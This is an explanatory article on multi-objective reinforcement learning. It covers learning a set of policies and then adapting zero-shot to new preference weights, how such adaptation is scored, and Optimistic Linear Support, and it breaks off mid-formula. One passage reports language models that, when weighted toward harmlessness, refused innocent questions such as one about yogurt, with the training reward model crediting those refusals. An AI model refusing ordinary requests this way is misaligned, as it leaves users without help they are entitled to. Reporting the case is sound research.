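# Zero-shot adaptation to unseen human preferences: learning a set of policies first and choosing among them at test time

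## What is the two-phase design, and what problem does it solve?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate reward for each objective. A robot might receive one reward for speed and another for saving energy. The two usually conflict, so the best policy depends on how much a given person cares about each.

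The two-phase design has a learning phase and an adaptation phase. In the first, the agent learns good behaviour for a range of possible trade-offs, before anyone has said which one they want. In the second, someone specifies a trade-off, and the agent finds and runs the behaviour that suits it, ideally without further training.

### The trouble with fixing one reward in advance

This formulation comes from Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*. One of their test cases is an automated telephone line that helps callers find a restaurant in Cambridge. Callers want the right answer and a short call. The system sometimes mishears them (the simulation has a 15% error rate), so an extra question can rescue a call that would otherwise fail, but it also makes the call longer. Yang and colleagues score each turn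 at −1 and a successful call at +20, and they describe the usual practice as averaging the two scores with equal weights.

With that half-and-half weighting, each extra turn subtracts 0.5 from the reward and success adds 10. Ignoring discounting, another question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. That threshold drops to 1.25 points if success has a weight of 0.8, and rises to 20 if it has a weight of 0.2. The weighting thus determines how readily the assistant asks questions. Yang and colleagues point out that too high a weight on success makes the policy insensitive to annoying actions, as long as the call eventually succeeds. Tuning the weights can't solve this problem, because callers differ. Someone asking for a weather report may welcome detail that a driver waiting for directions would not.

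Combining several objectives into one requires weights, which may not exist yet when training has to happen. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) makes this point in response to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals can be expressed as maximising the sum of a single reward signal. The hypothesis supports a reasonable argument that multiple objectives need no special methods. The survey gives the example of a public transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution. Economists might be able to price both, with the operator paying for pollution using credits whose market price changes daily. The weights would then be known each morning, but if the network is too complex to replan every day, the planning has to be done before the price is known. The difficulty in this example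 is purely one of timing and doesn't depend on people being vague about what they want.

### Return vectors, utilities and the policies worth keeping

The formal object is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward for each step, whereas this one has a vector **r** with one entry for each objective. A policy π then has a return vector, the expected discounted total on each objective:

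**V**(π) = E[ **r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + … ].

A preference is a weight vector **w** of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Under a linear utility, the value of a policy π to a person with preference **w** is the weighted sum **w** · **V**(π). Some preferences are not linear, but assuming linearity makes training much simpler. Weighting the total rewards gives the same result as weighting the rewards at every step and then adding them up, so once **w** is fixed, the agent has an ordinary single-reward problem. Each preference therefore defines its own standard training task, and all of these tasks share the same environment.

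One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, or the set of their return vectors. The convex coverage set is usually smaller. For every possible **w**, it contains at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues define it so that it can leave out duplicates, while Yang and colleagues include every point of the front that is best for some **w**, so the two definitions differ only where policies tie.

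### Four policies

Suppose a robot can follow four policies, each with a return vector whose first number measures speed and whose second measures energy saved. Let p be the weight on speed and 1 − p the weight on energy saved.

| Policy | Return vector | Utility | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 1 + 9p | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| B | (8, 6) | 6 + 2p | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
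| C | (4, 7) | 7 − 3p | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| D | (1, 10) | 10 − 9p | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Each utility is a straight line in p, and the best choice at any p is the one with the highest line. D and B cross where 10 − 9p = 6 + 2p, at p = 4/11 (about 0.36). B and A cross where 6 + 2p = 1 + 9p, at p = 5/7 (about 0.71). So D is best when the weight on speed is below 4/11, B is best between 4/11 and 5/7, and A is best above 5/7.

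C is never the best policy, because it beats B only when the weight p is below 1/5 and beats D only when p is above 1/2. No other policy dominates C, however, since it saves more energy than A or B and is faster than D. C therefore belongs to the Pareto front of these four policies but lies outside the convex coverage set, {A, B, D}. An agent that serves only linear preferences can discard C without any loss.

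Whether C belongs on the front also depends on what counts as a policy. A robot that tossed a coin before each run to choose between B and D would average (4.5, 8), which is better than C on both objectives. If such mixtures are acceptable and people care about the long-run average, C is no longer on the front. It stays on the front if the robot must behave predictably or if people care about the outcome of each run.

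### Learning first, choosing later

In Yang and colleagues' learning phase, the agent learns a set of policies that corresponds to the entire convex coverage set. The set must include an optimal policy for any linear preference **w**, and each policy in it must be best, or tied for best, under at least one such preference. The robot therefore learns A, B and D, and a rule for when to use each. The agent can store these policies separately, but Yang and colleagues train one neural network that takes **w** as an input alongside the current state. Their method, envelope Q-learning, lets experience gathered under one preference improve behaviour under another.

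The adaptation phase has two forms. In the first, a person supplies the preference. If a user tells the robot that speed deserves a weight of 0.8, the agent compares the policies' scores of 8.2, 7.6 and 2.8 and runs A. In the network version, the agent feeds the weights into the network and acts on the output, without comparing policies.

In the second form, the agent has to infer a preference that nobody states. Yang and colleagues' agent tries behaviours in the new task, receives only a single overall reward, and searches for the weights under which its existing policies earn the most. The four-policy example shows why this can be quick. If the robot runs A and receives a score of 6.4, then 1 + 9p = 6.4, so p is 0.6 and the robot should use B. With two objectives and no noise, one trial is enough to find the weights. The agent needs more trials when returns vary from run to run, as real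 ones do, or when more objectives add more unknown weights.

An agent can also learn from what a person does. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) note in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a decision-maker's preferences are often unavailable even when their behaviour can be observed. Such behaviour tends to provide less information than a score. If someone chooses B over A and D, we learn only that their p lies between 4/11 and 5/7. That is enough for this robot because B is the best policy throughout the interval, but it would not be enough if the family contained another policy that was best for part of that range.

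In both forms, the agent is tested on unseen preferences, meaning weight vectors not used in training. If only the training weights came up again, a lookup table from weights to policies would be enough.

### One policy for everyone, or one for each person

The simplest alternative to the two-phase design is a single compromise policy. Yang and colleagues say that methods that merge the objectives before training learn only an "average" policy, and with linear utilities this is almost literally true. The average of **w** · **V**(π) over users equals the average **w** multiplied by **V**(π), so the policy that maximises average utility is the one that best suits the average user. If the robot's users are spread evenly over p, the average user has p = 0.5 and everyone gets B. A user with p = 0.9 then receives 7.8, where A would give 9.1. At p = 0.1 the shortfall is larger, with B giving 6.2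 and D 9.1. Averaged over all users, B yields 7.0, while choosing among A, B and D yields about 8.0.

How much a compromise loses depends on how widely users' preferences vary and how much the policies differ. If everyone's p had been between 0.4 and 0.7, B alone would have served them perfectly and the other policies would have been unnecessary. In the restaurant experiment, Yang and colleagues drew the simulated callers' preferences from a nearly uniform distribution, so they varied widely. They compared their preference-conditioned assistants with assistants trained on a single fixed weighting (0.5/0.5, 0.2/0.8 or 0.8/0.2). The fixed assistants succeeded equally often whatever the caller wanted. The preference-conditioned assistants succeeded more often as the caller put more weight on success, as intended, though no human callers took part.

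Retraining for each person avoids the compromise but takes more time and computation. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call a separate policy for every preference "naive but inefficient" and treat one network conditioned on the preference as more scalable. Retraining is inefficient because different preferences can lead to the same policy. For example, a hundred robot users with different weightings would need a hundred training runs, which would keep finding the same three policies.

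Roijers and colleagues acknowledge that learning a whole set of policies takes more computation than learning one, but argue that the work happens once, in advance, when computing power is easier to come by. In the restaurant experiment, every method trained on 3,000 dialogues, so covering all the preferences took no more conversations than covering one. The multi-objective methods did need more computation, because they replayed each recorded step under 32 sampled weightings. For a system with one user and a known, stable, linear preference, the extra work brings little benefit, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted reward is the sensible choice.

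The design leaves the weights open until deployment but fixes the list of objectives before training starts. Azmani, Nowé and Rădulescu (2026), in *From Reward-Free Pretraining to Pareto Fronts*, call this "early binding" and argue that it suits practice poorly because stakeholders who see the first results may want to add or drop an objective. If a pipeline solves for one weighting at a time, such a change can require dozens or hundreds of retraining runs. Azmani et al. propose leaving the objectives open as well ("late binding"), which makes the learning phase considerably more demanding.

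### Where the idea came from

The problem first appeared in Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, which considered an agent whose preference weights change over time. The agent stores a finite number of policies, picks a suitable one whenever a new weight vector arrives, and improves it. Natarajan and Tadepalli reasoned that a small number of optimal policies may cover the infinitely many weight vectors well, and they supported this with experiments on network routing and a version of the Buridan's ass problem. Their method reuses old policies but doesn't fully separate learning from use, because the agent keeps training after the weights change.

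In what Roijers and colleagues call the unknown weights scenario, a planning or learning phase returns a set of policies, a selection phase uses the weights to choose one once they are known, and an execution phase runs the chosen policy. In their decision support scenario, users never specify the weights and instead pick a policy by looking through the set. Roijers and colleagues include this second scenario because weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Both scenarios can use the same learning algorithm.

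Natarajan and Tadepalli's method was tabular, with a separate entry for every state, so it could not scale to problems with images or other high-dimensional inputs. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) used neural networks in the changing-weights setting. Yang and colleagues built directly on that work the same year. They changed the learning rule, proved that an idealised version of it converges, and made adaptation to unseen preferences, stated or hidden, the focus of their evaluation.

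### Two meanings of "offline" and several of "zero-shot"

The literature uses "offline" in two senses. Roijers and colleagues use it to mean that learning happens once, before the policy goes into use. In the second sense, now the common one, the agent learns from a recorded dataset and cannot try anything out for itself. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) uses the word this way. The restaurant assistant is offline only in the first sense, because it finished learning before deployment but learned by holding thousands of practice conversations. A less ambiguous name for the second sense is "fixed-dataset learning". Learning this way is much harder, because the recordings may contain no example of the behaviour that some preference calls for.

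The term "zero-shot" is used even more loosely. Touati and colleagues define it strictly as producing a good policy immediately once the reward is specified, using only elementary computations and no further planning or learning. They call a method truly zero-shot if it receives the reward as an explicit function, and few-shot if it receives a small sample of scored states, even though it still does no planning. By this standard, a robot that receives p = 0.8 adapts zero-shot. Yang and colleagues' agent adapts few-shot, which is also their term, when it has to infer a hidden preference. It needed 15 episodes to do so in a navigation task with six objectives and 100 in a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five.

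In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) ask how much computation the agent may do once the reward is known. Their strictest standard is "instant extraction", where the computation needed to find the policy does not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has learned. A network that takes the preference as an input meets this standard. Searching through a stored list does not, since a longer list takes longer to search, and they leave the status of such methods unclear. For three policies with known return vectors, the distinction makes little practical difference because the search requires only three small sums.

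It matters more when the agent does not know the returns of its stored behaviours. Azmani and colleagues describe their method as zero-shot because it never retrains. However, to choose a policy for a given weighting, it runs the candidates in the environment and compares their scores. It uses three trial episodes per candidate in Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark in which a submarine trades time against the value of what it finds. Such trials are easy to run in a simulator, but on the restaurant line each one would be a phone call with a customer who wanted a table.

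## How is adaptation to an unseen preference scored?

An agent can fail a new user either because it never learned the policy that suits them or because it learned that policy but chose a different one. Some common measures detect only the first failure.

Suppose the robot from the four-policy example has learned only A (10, 1) and D (1, 10), and always runs whichever of the two suits the user better. It lacks B (8, 6), which is the best policy when p, the weight on speed, is between 4/11 and 5/7. If users are spread evenly over p, B is best for 35% of them.

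### Coverage ratio and adaptation error

Yang and colleagues score the learning phase with a coverage ratio. Let F be the set of return vectors that the agent achieves and CCS the convex coverage set. A vector **x** in F counts as a match if some **y** in the CCS satisfies ‖**x** − **y**‖₁ / ‖**y**‖₁ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries and ε is a tolerance. Then

precision = matches / |F|, recall = matches / |CCS|,

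coverage ratio = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Both of the robot's policies belong to the coverage set {A, B, D}, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its coverage ratio is 0.8.

Every missing policy lowers recall by the same amount, regardless of how many users need it or how much they lose without it. Yang and colleagues tested methods on a tree with 64 fruits, each the best choice for some weighting of six nutrients. An older method, multi-objective fitted Q-iteration, had a coverage ratio of 0.197, which corresponds to finding 7 of the 64 fruits. Yet it fell short of the best attainable utility by only about 18% on average, presumably because one of the seven was often a decent substitute.

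That 18% is the adaptation error,

AE = E[ |U(**w**) − U\*(**w**)| / U\*(**w**) ],

where U(**w**) is the utility that the agent obtains under preference **w**, U\*(**w**) is the best that any policy in the coverage set offers, and the average runs over test preferences. At p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the robot has the right policy. At p = 0.5 it obtains 5.5 instead of 7.0, a loss of 21%. The adaptation error over these three users is about 0.07. Over evenly spread users it is about 0.04, and over the users at 0.1 and 0.9 alone it is zero, so the figure means little unless we know which preferences went into it.

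Dividing by the optimum also inflates the error when the optimum is close to zero. In Deep Sea Treasure, time costs are negative and treasure values are positive, so the best attainable utility passes through zero as the weights shift. This probably explains why fitted Q-iteration had an adaptation error of 139.6 there, against 0.152 for envelope Q-learning. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues convert the error into a score between 0 and 1, using 1 / (1 + α · AE), but they set α to 0.01 for Deep Sea Treasure and 10 for the fruit tree. Our robot's error of 0.07 would give a score of 0.999 with α at 0.01 and 0.58 with α at 10.

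### Averages and worst cases

Average utility is E[**w** · **V**(π_w)], where π_w is the policy the agent runs when given **w**. Computing it doesn't require knowing the optimum. For evenly spread users, the robot averages 7.75, and the full set would average 8.01. The loss is only 3%, but it falls entirely on the 35% of users who need B. They lose 11% on average, and the user at p = 0.5 loses 21%.

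*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends the average, which it calls the expected utility metric, when many policies from the set will be used, either over time or by different people. It also describes the maximal utility loss, which is the most that anyone loses by choosing from the learned set instead of the full one. For the robot, this loss is 1.5, at p = 0.5. An operator who serves thousands of people may care mainly about the average, but the user at p = 0.5 gains nothing from other people's good results. A plot of utility against preference would show both figures and which users bear the loss.

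A related measure, the ε-indicator, bounds the worst-case loss. Its additive form finds how much must be added to every entry of some learned vector to match each optimal one, and takes the largest of these amounts. Matching B requires adding 5 to A, so no linear user of the robot can lose more than 5, though the true maximum is 1.5. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out that the indicator does not measure expected loss, and proposes averaging the amounts instead of taking the largest.

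### Hypervolume, sparsity and episodic dominance

Hypervolume is the volume of objective space between a reference point **r** and the learned return vectors:

HV(F; **r**) = volume of the union, over all **v** in F, of the boxes from **r** to **v**.

With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles. If **r** is (0, 0), A and D each cover an area of 10 and overlap in an area of 1, so together they cover 19. Adding B raises the total to 54, and adding C (4, 7) raises it to 57, although no user with a linear utility would choose C. Counting the area C adds makes sense only if some users have non-linear utilities.

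| Policies learned | Coverage ratio | Adaptation error (p = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | Average utility | Worst loss | Hypervolume | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 7.00 | 4.0 | 48 | undefined |
| A, D | 0.80 | 0.07 | 7.75 | 1.5 | 19 | 162 |
| A, B, D | 1.00 | 0 | 8.01 | 0 | 54 | 47 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.86 | 0 | 8.01 | 0 | 57 | 21 |

B alone has more than twice the hypervolume of A and D together, even though it gives users lower expected utility and has a much larger worst-case loss. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* warns that a change in hypervolume need not mean a significant change in expected utility, and here the two measures rank the agents in opposite order.

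The result also depends on the reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. With **r** at (0, 0), lacking B lowers the robot's hypervolume by 65%. With **r** at (−10, −10), the hypervolume is 319 without B and 354 with it, so lacking B lowers it by only 10%. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says the lower bound on each objective should be chosen carefully, but that still leaves a wide range of possible reference points.

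Hypervolume also depends on the units of the objectives. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports hypervolumes of about 3 × 10⁴ for one simulated robot and 3 × 10¹⁰ for another, so a plain average over tasks would depend almost entirely on the second. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) rescales each objective so that the true front runs from 0 to 1, puts the reference point at 0 and divides by the hypervolume of the true front. This makes environments comparable, but our robot would score zero even though it serves 65% of users perfectly. A has the lowest energy saving on the front and D the lowest speed, so each rectangle has a side of length zero.

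Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions, and lower values are better. Yuan and colleagues sort the returns on each objective i into a list v_i(1), v_i(2), … and compute

SP = (1 / (|F| − 1)) · Σᵢ Σₖ (v_i(k) − v_i(k+1))².

Bad policies that resemble one another score very well on sparsity. The policies (3, 2) and (2, 3) have a sparsity of 2, against 47 for the full coverage set, though B beats both on both objectives. Yuan and colleagues saw this problem on recordings of a walking robot, where one way of scaling returns cut sparsity from 2,000 to 400 but also cut hypervolume by a fifth. They attribute this to the agent producing similar, low-quality solutions for different preferences.

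Episodic dominance compares two agents directly. Chen and colleagues define it as the share of preferences for which the first agent's episode is worth at least as much as the second's:

ED(1, 2) = E[ 1 if **w** · **g**₁ ≥ **w** · **g**₂, otherwise 0 ],

where **g** is the return vector of one episode. They use 500 random preferences with five random seeds each. Ties count as wins, so the robot with A and D scores 0.65 against one with A, B and D, despite never doing better than it. The reverse comparison gives 1, so it is worth computing both. Exact ties should be rare in the noisy continuous-control tasks that Chen and colleagues mainly study, but they are common in small discrete ones. The size of a win makes no difference either: an advantage of 0.01 counts as much as one of 5.

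### Did the agent run the right policy?

Coverage ratio, hypervolume and sparsity depend only on which return vectors the agent can produce. If a robot has learned policies A, B and D but swaps A and D when choosing between them, people who want speed get the slowest policy. The robot would still get the same scores on all three measures as one that chooses correctly.

Whether expected utility exposes the mistake depends on which of two formulas from the literature is used. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) uses E[max over **v** in F of **w** · **v**], which scores the best policy in the agent's set for each preference. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* scores the policy that the agent runs when given **w**, as in the average utility above. The muddled robot gets 8.01 from the first formula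 and 4.1 from the second. The two agree for a stored list of policies with known returns, because the agent can look up the maximum. They can differ for a preference-conditioned network, where only the second measures adaptation. The difference is the extra utility that the agent could have delivered by behaving as it does for some other preference, and we can measure it without knowing the optimum.

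*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by a different Yang and Sun and their colleagues, addresses the same failure. It defines an outcome as aligned with a preference if the outcome lies between the best outcomes for the preferences on either side. This definition has to be read one objective at a time, because weights that sum to 1 can't all rise together. For the robot, putting more weight on speed should never make it slower. The muddled robot fails this test. A robot whose outcomes move from (2, 3) to (3, 2) has its policies in the right order but still performs poorly on both objectives, so alignment can't replace a measure of utility.

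*One Model for All* (2026), which is about language models, defines alignment more strictly, requiring the normalised rewards to match the weights themselves. This can conflict with maximising linear utility. In the paper's toy example, an agent divides 200 steps between fishing and gathering wood, and each step succeeds half the time, so any split yields about 100 items. For someone with weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, a matching 60/40 split has a linear utility of 52, while gathering only wood has a utility of 60. Before scoring such an agent, we have to decide whether the weights describe the value of each item or the mixture the person wants.

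### What makes a preference unseen?

Yang and colleagues draw their test preferences from the same distribution as their training preferences, so a test weighting is almost certainly new but may be very close to one used in training. The restaurant assistant trained on 3,000 dialogues with randomly drawn weightings, which puts neighbouring weights about 0.0003 apart. A lookup table that stored a good policy for each training weight and used the policy for the nearest weight would do almost as well as an agent that had learned how preferences relate to behaviour. Randomly drawn test preferences are a harder test with six objectives, because the same number of training weights leaves much wider gaps.

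*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on steerable humanoid robots, still evaluates 50 preferences drawn from the training distribution, a Dirichlet(0.5), which favours lopsided weightings. With two objectives, only 23% of its draws would fall in the range where our robot needs policy B, compared with 35% of uniform draws, so the lack of policy B would look less serious.

A more demanding test leaves a whole region of preferences out of training. Yuan and colleagues remove recordings from the middle of the range to test interpolation, and from both ends to test extrapolation. Interpolation can be harder than it sounds. If our robot trained only on p below 0.3 and above 0.8, either D or A would be optimal at every weight it saw, so it would have no reason to learn B. If it trained only on p between 0.4 and 0.7, it would learn B but still have to discover A and D. In either case, the held-out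 region needs its own score, because averaging over all preferences makes the failure look smaller.

Extrapolation is possible only if training omits at least one corner, meaning a weight vector that puts all the weight on one objective. Every valid weighting is a mixture of the corners, so an agent trained on all of them can only interpolate. Chen and colleagues ran one experiment that trained on just the corners and the equal weighting, so it could test only interpolation.

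Other tests change something besides the weights. Chen and colleagues also add objectives, such as jump height, to a hopping robot's task after training. Teoh and colleagues keep the objectives but vary the starting states and dynamics of the environment. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy* holds out one of six simulated robots. Its agent first trains on a few recordings from the new robot, so the adaptation is few-shot.

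*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains language models using reward models (networks that grade replies) as the objectives, and also grades the finished systems with reward models not used in training. When given preferences that favoured harmlessness, the systems refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer gave credit for these refusals, but the held-out scorer penalised them. A system can therefore follow the stated weights even when an objective doesn't measure what its name suggests. Tests with new people are a stronger check, because what real users want may not match any randomly drawn weight vector.

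### Scoring without a known optimum

Calculating the coverage ratio and adaptation error requires the true coverage set, which Yang and colleagues had only for their two synthetic tasks, Deep Sea Treasure with its 10 treasures and the fruit tree. For the restaurant task, they reported average utility, which was 2.65 for envelope Q-learning and 2.38 for a network that used the older, scalarised updates. We can rank the two methods from these results, but we can't tell whether 2.65 is close to the best possible.

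One remedy is to train a specialist for comparison. Chen and colleagues rescale utility separately for each preference, so that random actions score 0 and an expert trained with a standard single-objective algorithm scores 100:

score = 100 · (U − U_random) / (U_expert − U_random).

This normalisation avoids dividing by an optimum near zero, provided the expert clearly beats random behaviour. However, each test preference needs its own expert, which the two-phase design is meant to make unnecessary for users. The expert may also fall short of the optimum, so scores can exceed 100. Chen and colleagues summarise the scores across tasks with means, medians and interquartile means. The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters, which limits the effect of extreme results but makes it a poor way to find badly served users.

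Teoh and colleagues approximate an unknown front by pooling the non-dominated results of specialists trained separately in each environment. Yuan and colleagues train a network to predict the best attainable returns for each preference and measure the distance from its predictions. With recorded data, the best trajectories in the dataset can also serve as the reference. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy* uses them this way when it selects examples for further training, but cautions that they may not be optimal. All of these references can have the same gaps as the agent. If neither the specialists nor the recordings include anything like B, a robot that knows only A and D will appear to have learned everything.

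## How many policies does it take to serve every preference?

If a robot has learned only A and D, its results don't show that B exists. Trying more weightings would eventually find B, but there are infinitely many, and each requires a full training run. With linear preferences, the robot can limit the search to a short list of weightings and determine when the list is complete.

### Why a finite set can be enough

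The best utility available under preference **w** is

V\*(**w**) = max over π of **w** · **V**(π).

For the robot, V\* follows the highest of the policies' utility lines, switching from D's line to B's at p = 4/11 and from B's to A's at p = 5/7. Such a function is piecewise linear, and it is convex because one line can overtake another as p rises only if its slope is higher.

V\* has finitely many pieces whenever the environment has finitely many states and actions. Fixing the weights leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ such policies, or about a million, so V\* has at most that many pieces. Most of those policies aren't optimal for any weighting, so the coverage set is usually far smaller, but we can't tell from this bound how much smaller. The bound doesn't apply to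 a robot that can choose any speed on a continuous scale. The robot's return vectors may lie on a smooth curve, with a slightly different best policy for every weighting, in which case a finite set of policies can only approximate V\*.

### Testing the crossings

Optimistic Linear Support builds the coverage set one policy at a time. Roijers developed it for planning, where the agent already knows how the environment works, and Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to agents that have to learn. Its solver can be any single-objective algorithm that takes fixed weights, finds a good policy and returns that policy's score on each objective.

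In the robot example, the method starts at the two extremes. Solving at p = 1 gives A, and solving at p = 0 gives D. Their lines cross at p = 0.5, where both are worth 5.5, so the method solves there next and finds B, which is worth 7 there. B's line crosses D's at p = 4/11 and A's at p = 5/7. The method solves at these two crossings next, and stops when it finds nothing better at either.

| Solve | Weight on speed | Best stored utility | Optimistic ceiling | Result |
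|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | A, worth 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | none | D, worth 10 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 10 | B, worth 7 |
| 4 | 4/11 | 6.73 | 7.82 | nothing better |
| 5 | 5/7 | 7.43 | 8.29 | nothing better |

Testing only the crossings and the two extremes is enough because V\* is convex, meaning that it is either straight or bends upwards. Between two neighbouring crossings, the best stored policy's utility is a straight line, so the gap between it and V\* is also convex. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of its ends, so if the robot can't do better at any crossing or at either extreme, it can't do better anywhere. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) credits the general theorem to Cheng's 1988 work on partially observable decision processes.

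The optimistic ceilings in the table determine which crossing to test first. The first two solves show that no policy scores above 10 on speed or on energy saved. A policy with returns of (10, 10) is still possible, and at p = 0.5 it would be worth 10, which is 4.5 more than the best stored policy. Solving at p = 0.5 then shows that no policy's two returns add up to more than 14. The best vector still possible for p = 4/11 is now (4, 10), which beats the stored policies by 1.09. For p = 5/7 it is (10, 4), which beats them by 0.86, so the robot tests 4/11 first. With more objectives, a small linear program finds these ceilings.

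Given the same numbers, an operator who would accept a loss of up to 1.1 for any user could stop after the third solve. The full run takes five solves to find three policies, because two of the solves only confirm that no policy is missing. With two objectives, a coverage set of n policies generally takes 2n − 1 solves, or 19 for a Deep Sea Treasure map where the set contains one policy for each of ten treasures.

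### When the solver makes mistakes

These guarantees depend on the solver. If every policy it returns is within ε of the best for its weights, the set is within ε of the best for every preference. Such an ε is often available for a planner, but not for deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Mossalam and colleagues therefore compute the ceilings as if all earlier results had been optimal, and they call the outcome a heuristic.

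One failed training run would be enough to lose B on the robot. If training at p = 0.5 goes badly and the solver returns A again, the method discards the result because it offers no improvement, marks the crossing as explored, and stops with only A and D. The user at p = 0.5 then loses 1.5, and the stopping test does not detect this loss.

Mossalam and colleagues used a network that outputs a separate value for each action and objective. They also tried starting each solve from the network trained on the nearest earlier preference weights, either copying it whole or resetting its last layer. On Deep Sea Treasure, they compared the learned sets with an exact planner's and measured the largest loss for any preference. Resetting the last layer worked best, both when the agent received its coordinates and when it received an image of the map. Copying the whole network significantly increased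 the error when the copied policy was already optimal for the new preference weights. This is a serious drawback because nearly half of all solves only confirm a policy the agent already has. Longer training reduced the error up to 4,000 episodes, but the error was higher again at 10,000, which they attributed to overfitting.

### More objectives, more corners

With two objectives, each policy in the coverage set is best on one stretch of the line from p = 0 to p = 1. With three, the possible weightings form a triangle, and each policy is best on a polygon inside it. The points to test are the corners of these polygons, where three policies tie, or two tie on the triangle's edge. Researchers call these points corner weights, a term that also covers the extremes, where one objective has all the weight.

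A set of n policies has at most n + 1 corner weights with two objectives and 2n + 1 with three. Each added objective gives regions another direction in which to meet, and the limit eventually grows much faster than the number of policies. Yang and colleagues' fruit tree has six objectives and 64 best policies. The limit for 64 policies would be 65 corner weights with two objectives and 129 with three. With six, the standard geometric limit on a polyhedron's vertices is about 52,000.

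That is a worst case, and real problems may have far fewer. Still, Alegre and colleagues note that the number of solves grows with the number of policies plus the number of corner weights. Confirming that the set is complete can therefore take much more computation than finding it. A single network that takes the preference as an input avoids these solves, but it has no test for when to stop.

### Combining stored policies

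In the methods described so far, the agent picks one stored policy and follows it to the end. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) lets the agent choose a stored policy again at every step, so it can behave in ways that no single stored policy would.

Their method describes each step by a vector of features **φ**, and assumes that the reward is **φ** · **w**. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π:

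**ψ**^π(s, a) = E[ **φ**₀ + γ**φ**₁ + γ²**φ**₂ + … ].

The value of that action under any weights **w** is then **ψ**^π(s, a) · **w**. Given new weights, the agent can re-evaluate every stored policy with a dot product instead of running or retraining it.

If the features are the rewards for the separate objectives, successor features are return vectors from a given state and action. Alegre and colleagues use this equivalence to carry results from one field to the other. One difference is that Barreto's weights can be negative, for example, for objects the agent should avoid. Adding a copy of the feature with its sign reversed removes the need for a negative weight, but rescaling the weights to sum to 1 does not. Azmani and colleagues use forward-backward representations, which don't require choosing features in advance.

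Generalised policy improvement uses these values to choose an action:

π(s) = the action a that maximises max over i of **ψ**^πᵢ(s, a) · **w**.

The agent calculates how much reward it would get by taking each action and then following each stored policy. It takes the action with the highest result, then repeats the comparison in the next state.

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor, with item 1 three steps to the left and item 2 three steps to the right. Each item is worth 1 on its own objective. One stored policy walks to item 1 and stops there, with returns of (1, 0). The other walks to item 2 and stops, with returns of (0, 1). Under weights of (0.5, 0.5), each policy is worth 0.5, and so is the better of the two. (Assume a discount so slight that it only breaks ties in favour of sooner rewards.)

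Both directions look equally good at the start. If the robot goes left, it picks up item 1, and the first policy would then stay there and gain nothing more. The second policy would still walk to item 2 from there, so stepping right is worth 0.5. The robot turns round, collects item 2 and finishes with 1.0. Optimistic Linear Support would have tested p = 0.5, where the two policies' values cross, and used another training run to find a policy that collects both items.

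Combining policies doesn't always find the best behaviour. If the run ended as soon as the robot picked anything up, the robot would still earn 0.5. If there were also a box worth 0.8 on both objectives several steps down a side passage, the best choice would be to fetch it, but the combined policy wouldn't, because neither stored policy ever heads that way. For the same reason, we can't tell from their return vectors alone whether the earlier robot could combine A and D into B.

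### How good is the combined policy?

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than any stored policy, apart from an allowance for errors in the value estimates. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, then for every state and action

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max over i of Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ),

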